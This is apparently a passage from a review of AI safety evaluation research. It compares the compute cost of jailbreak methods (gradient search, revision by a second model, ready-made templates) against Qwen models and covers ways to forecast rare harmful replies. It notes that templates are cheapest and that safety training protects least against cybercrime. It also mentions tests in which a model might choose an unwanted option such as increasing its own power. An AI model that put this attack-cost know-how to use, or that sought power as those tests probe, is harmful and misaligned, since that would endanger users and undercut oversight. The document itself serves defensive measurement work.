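Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured cost in arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. They added up the cost of running the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, then plotted the share of successful attacks against the average cost so far. If R(λ) is the success rate within λ tries and C(λ) is the average cost of those tries, the cost of reaching 50% success is

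$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

They tested ten models with three classes of search: one that follows the target's gradients, one in which a second language model revises the request, and one that applies ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten tries. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests, with the cost of 50% success in trillions of operations and the success rate within ten tries in brackets:

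| Parameters | Gradient search | Revision by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The computation needed for an attack rose 20-fold for gradient search and 2.8-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest. The success rate at ten tries doesn't show this because it counts all tries equally, even though one try of gradient search runs the target on 128 candidate texts and one try with a template runs it once. On the largest model, gradient search had a success rate of 73% and templates 94%, but gradient search needed nearly 18 times as much computation to reach 50% success. The success rate at ten tries also doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first try from one that fails on the tenth.

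Much of the 20-fold rise would have occurred even if the larger model had failed after the same number of tries, so the rise overstates how much better it resists attack. Gradient search consists mostly of running the model, and each run takes about 15 times as much compute because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. An attacker who can choose among the three methods would pick the cheapest, so the rise that matters to the developer is the one from 8.2 to 22.8.

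The choice of attack can change which of two models looks safer. Within ten tries, gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and on 67% of requests to a version with extra safety training. The other two methods did worse against the safety-trained version, with one falling from 98% to 75% and the other from 86% to 83%. The highest success rate among the three methods therefore fell from 98% to 83%, but the protection varied by kind of harm. With templates, the effort needed to reach 50% success against the safety-trained model differed about fivefold between kinds of harm and was lowest for cybercrime.

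The judge in these tests was a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and each attack stopped at the first reply the judge labelled harmful. If it mislabelled harmless replies, some attacks could have appeared to need less compute than they did. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks, which might have needed even less compute. Counting operations also leaves out the human work of writing good templates.

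Ten tries is also a small number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes using a small test to predict how many tries an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, such as 90%. This accounts for an attacker's persistence, but it still treats every try as taking the same effort.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may also want to know what will happen when millions of people use a model without trying to break it. Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test, forecast three quantities. The first is the highest chance of a harmful reply among n queries. The second is the share of queries whose chance exceeds some threshold. The third is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once:

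$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the chance for query i. This total can be high when every query looks safe. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is more than 99% likely.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% over all settings. But the average error over all settings was about 50-fold. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by about 3,000-fold or more on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply, made from 1,000 queries, were off by about 20-fold on average, compared with about 300-fold for the simpler method that fits all the scores.

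Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful text, which takes little computation. That probability understates the danger because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. Their predictions of whether the highest risk would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

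When harmful replies are rare, estimating how often a model gives them takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a form of importance sampling that draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. This method can estimate the probability of a harmful reply from 500 samples when that probability is about one in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast unwanted choices by a model that nobody was attacking. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was unwanted, such as increasing the model's own power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the unwanted option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions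 may not match what it does in open-ended work.

All these forecasts depend on where the queries come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from random numbers, so every model gets prompts from exactly the same distribution. They use a form of multi-level splitting to estimate how often a model writes far too much or repeats itself. This allows fair comparisons between models, but users wouldn't send these prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use.

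*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take earlier conversations with users, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They can then check the forecast against what happens after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Like any random sample, though, the replayed conversations will usually miss very rare events.
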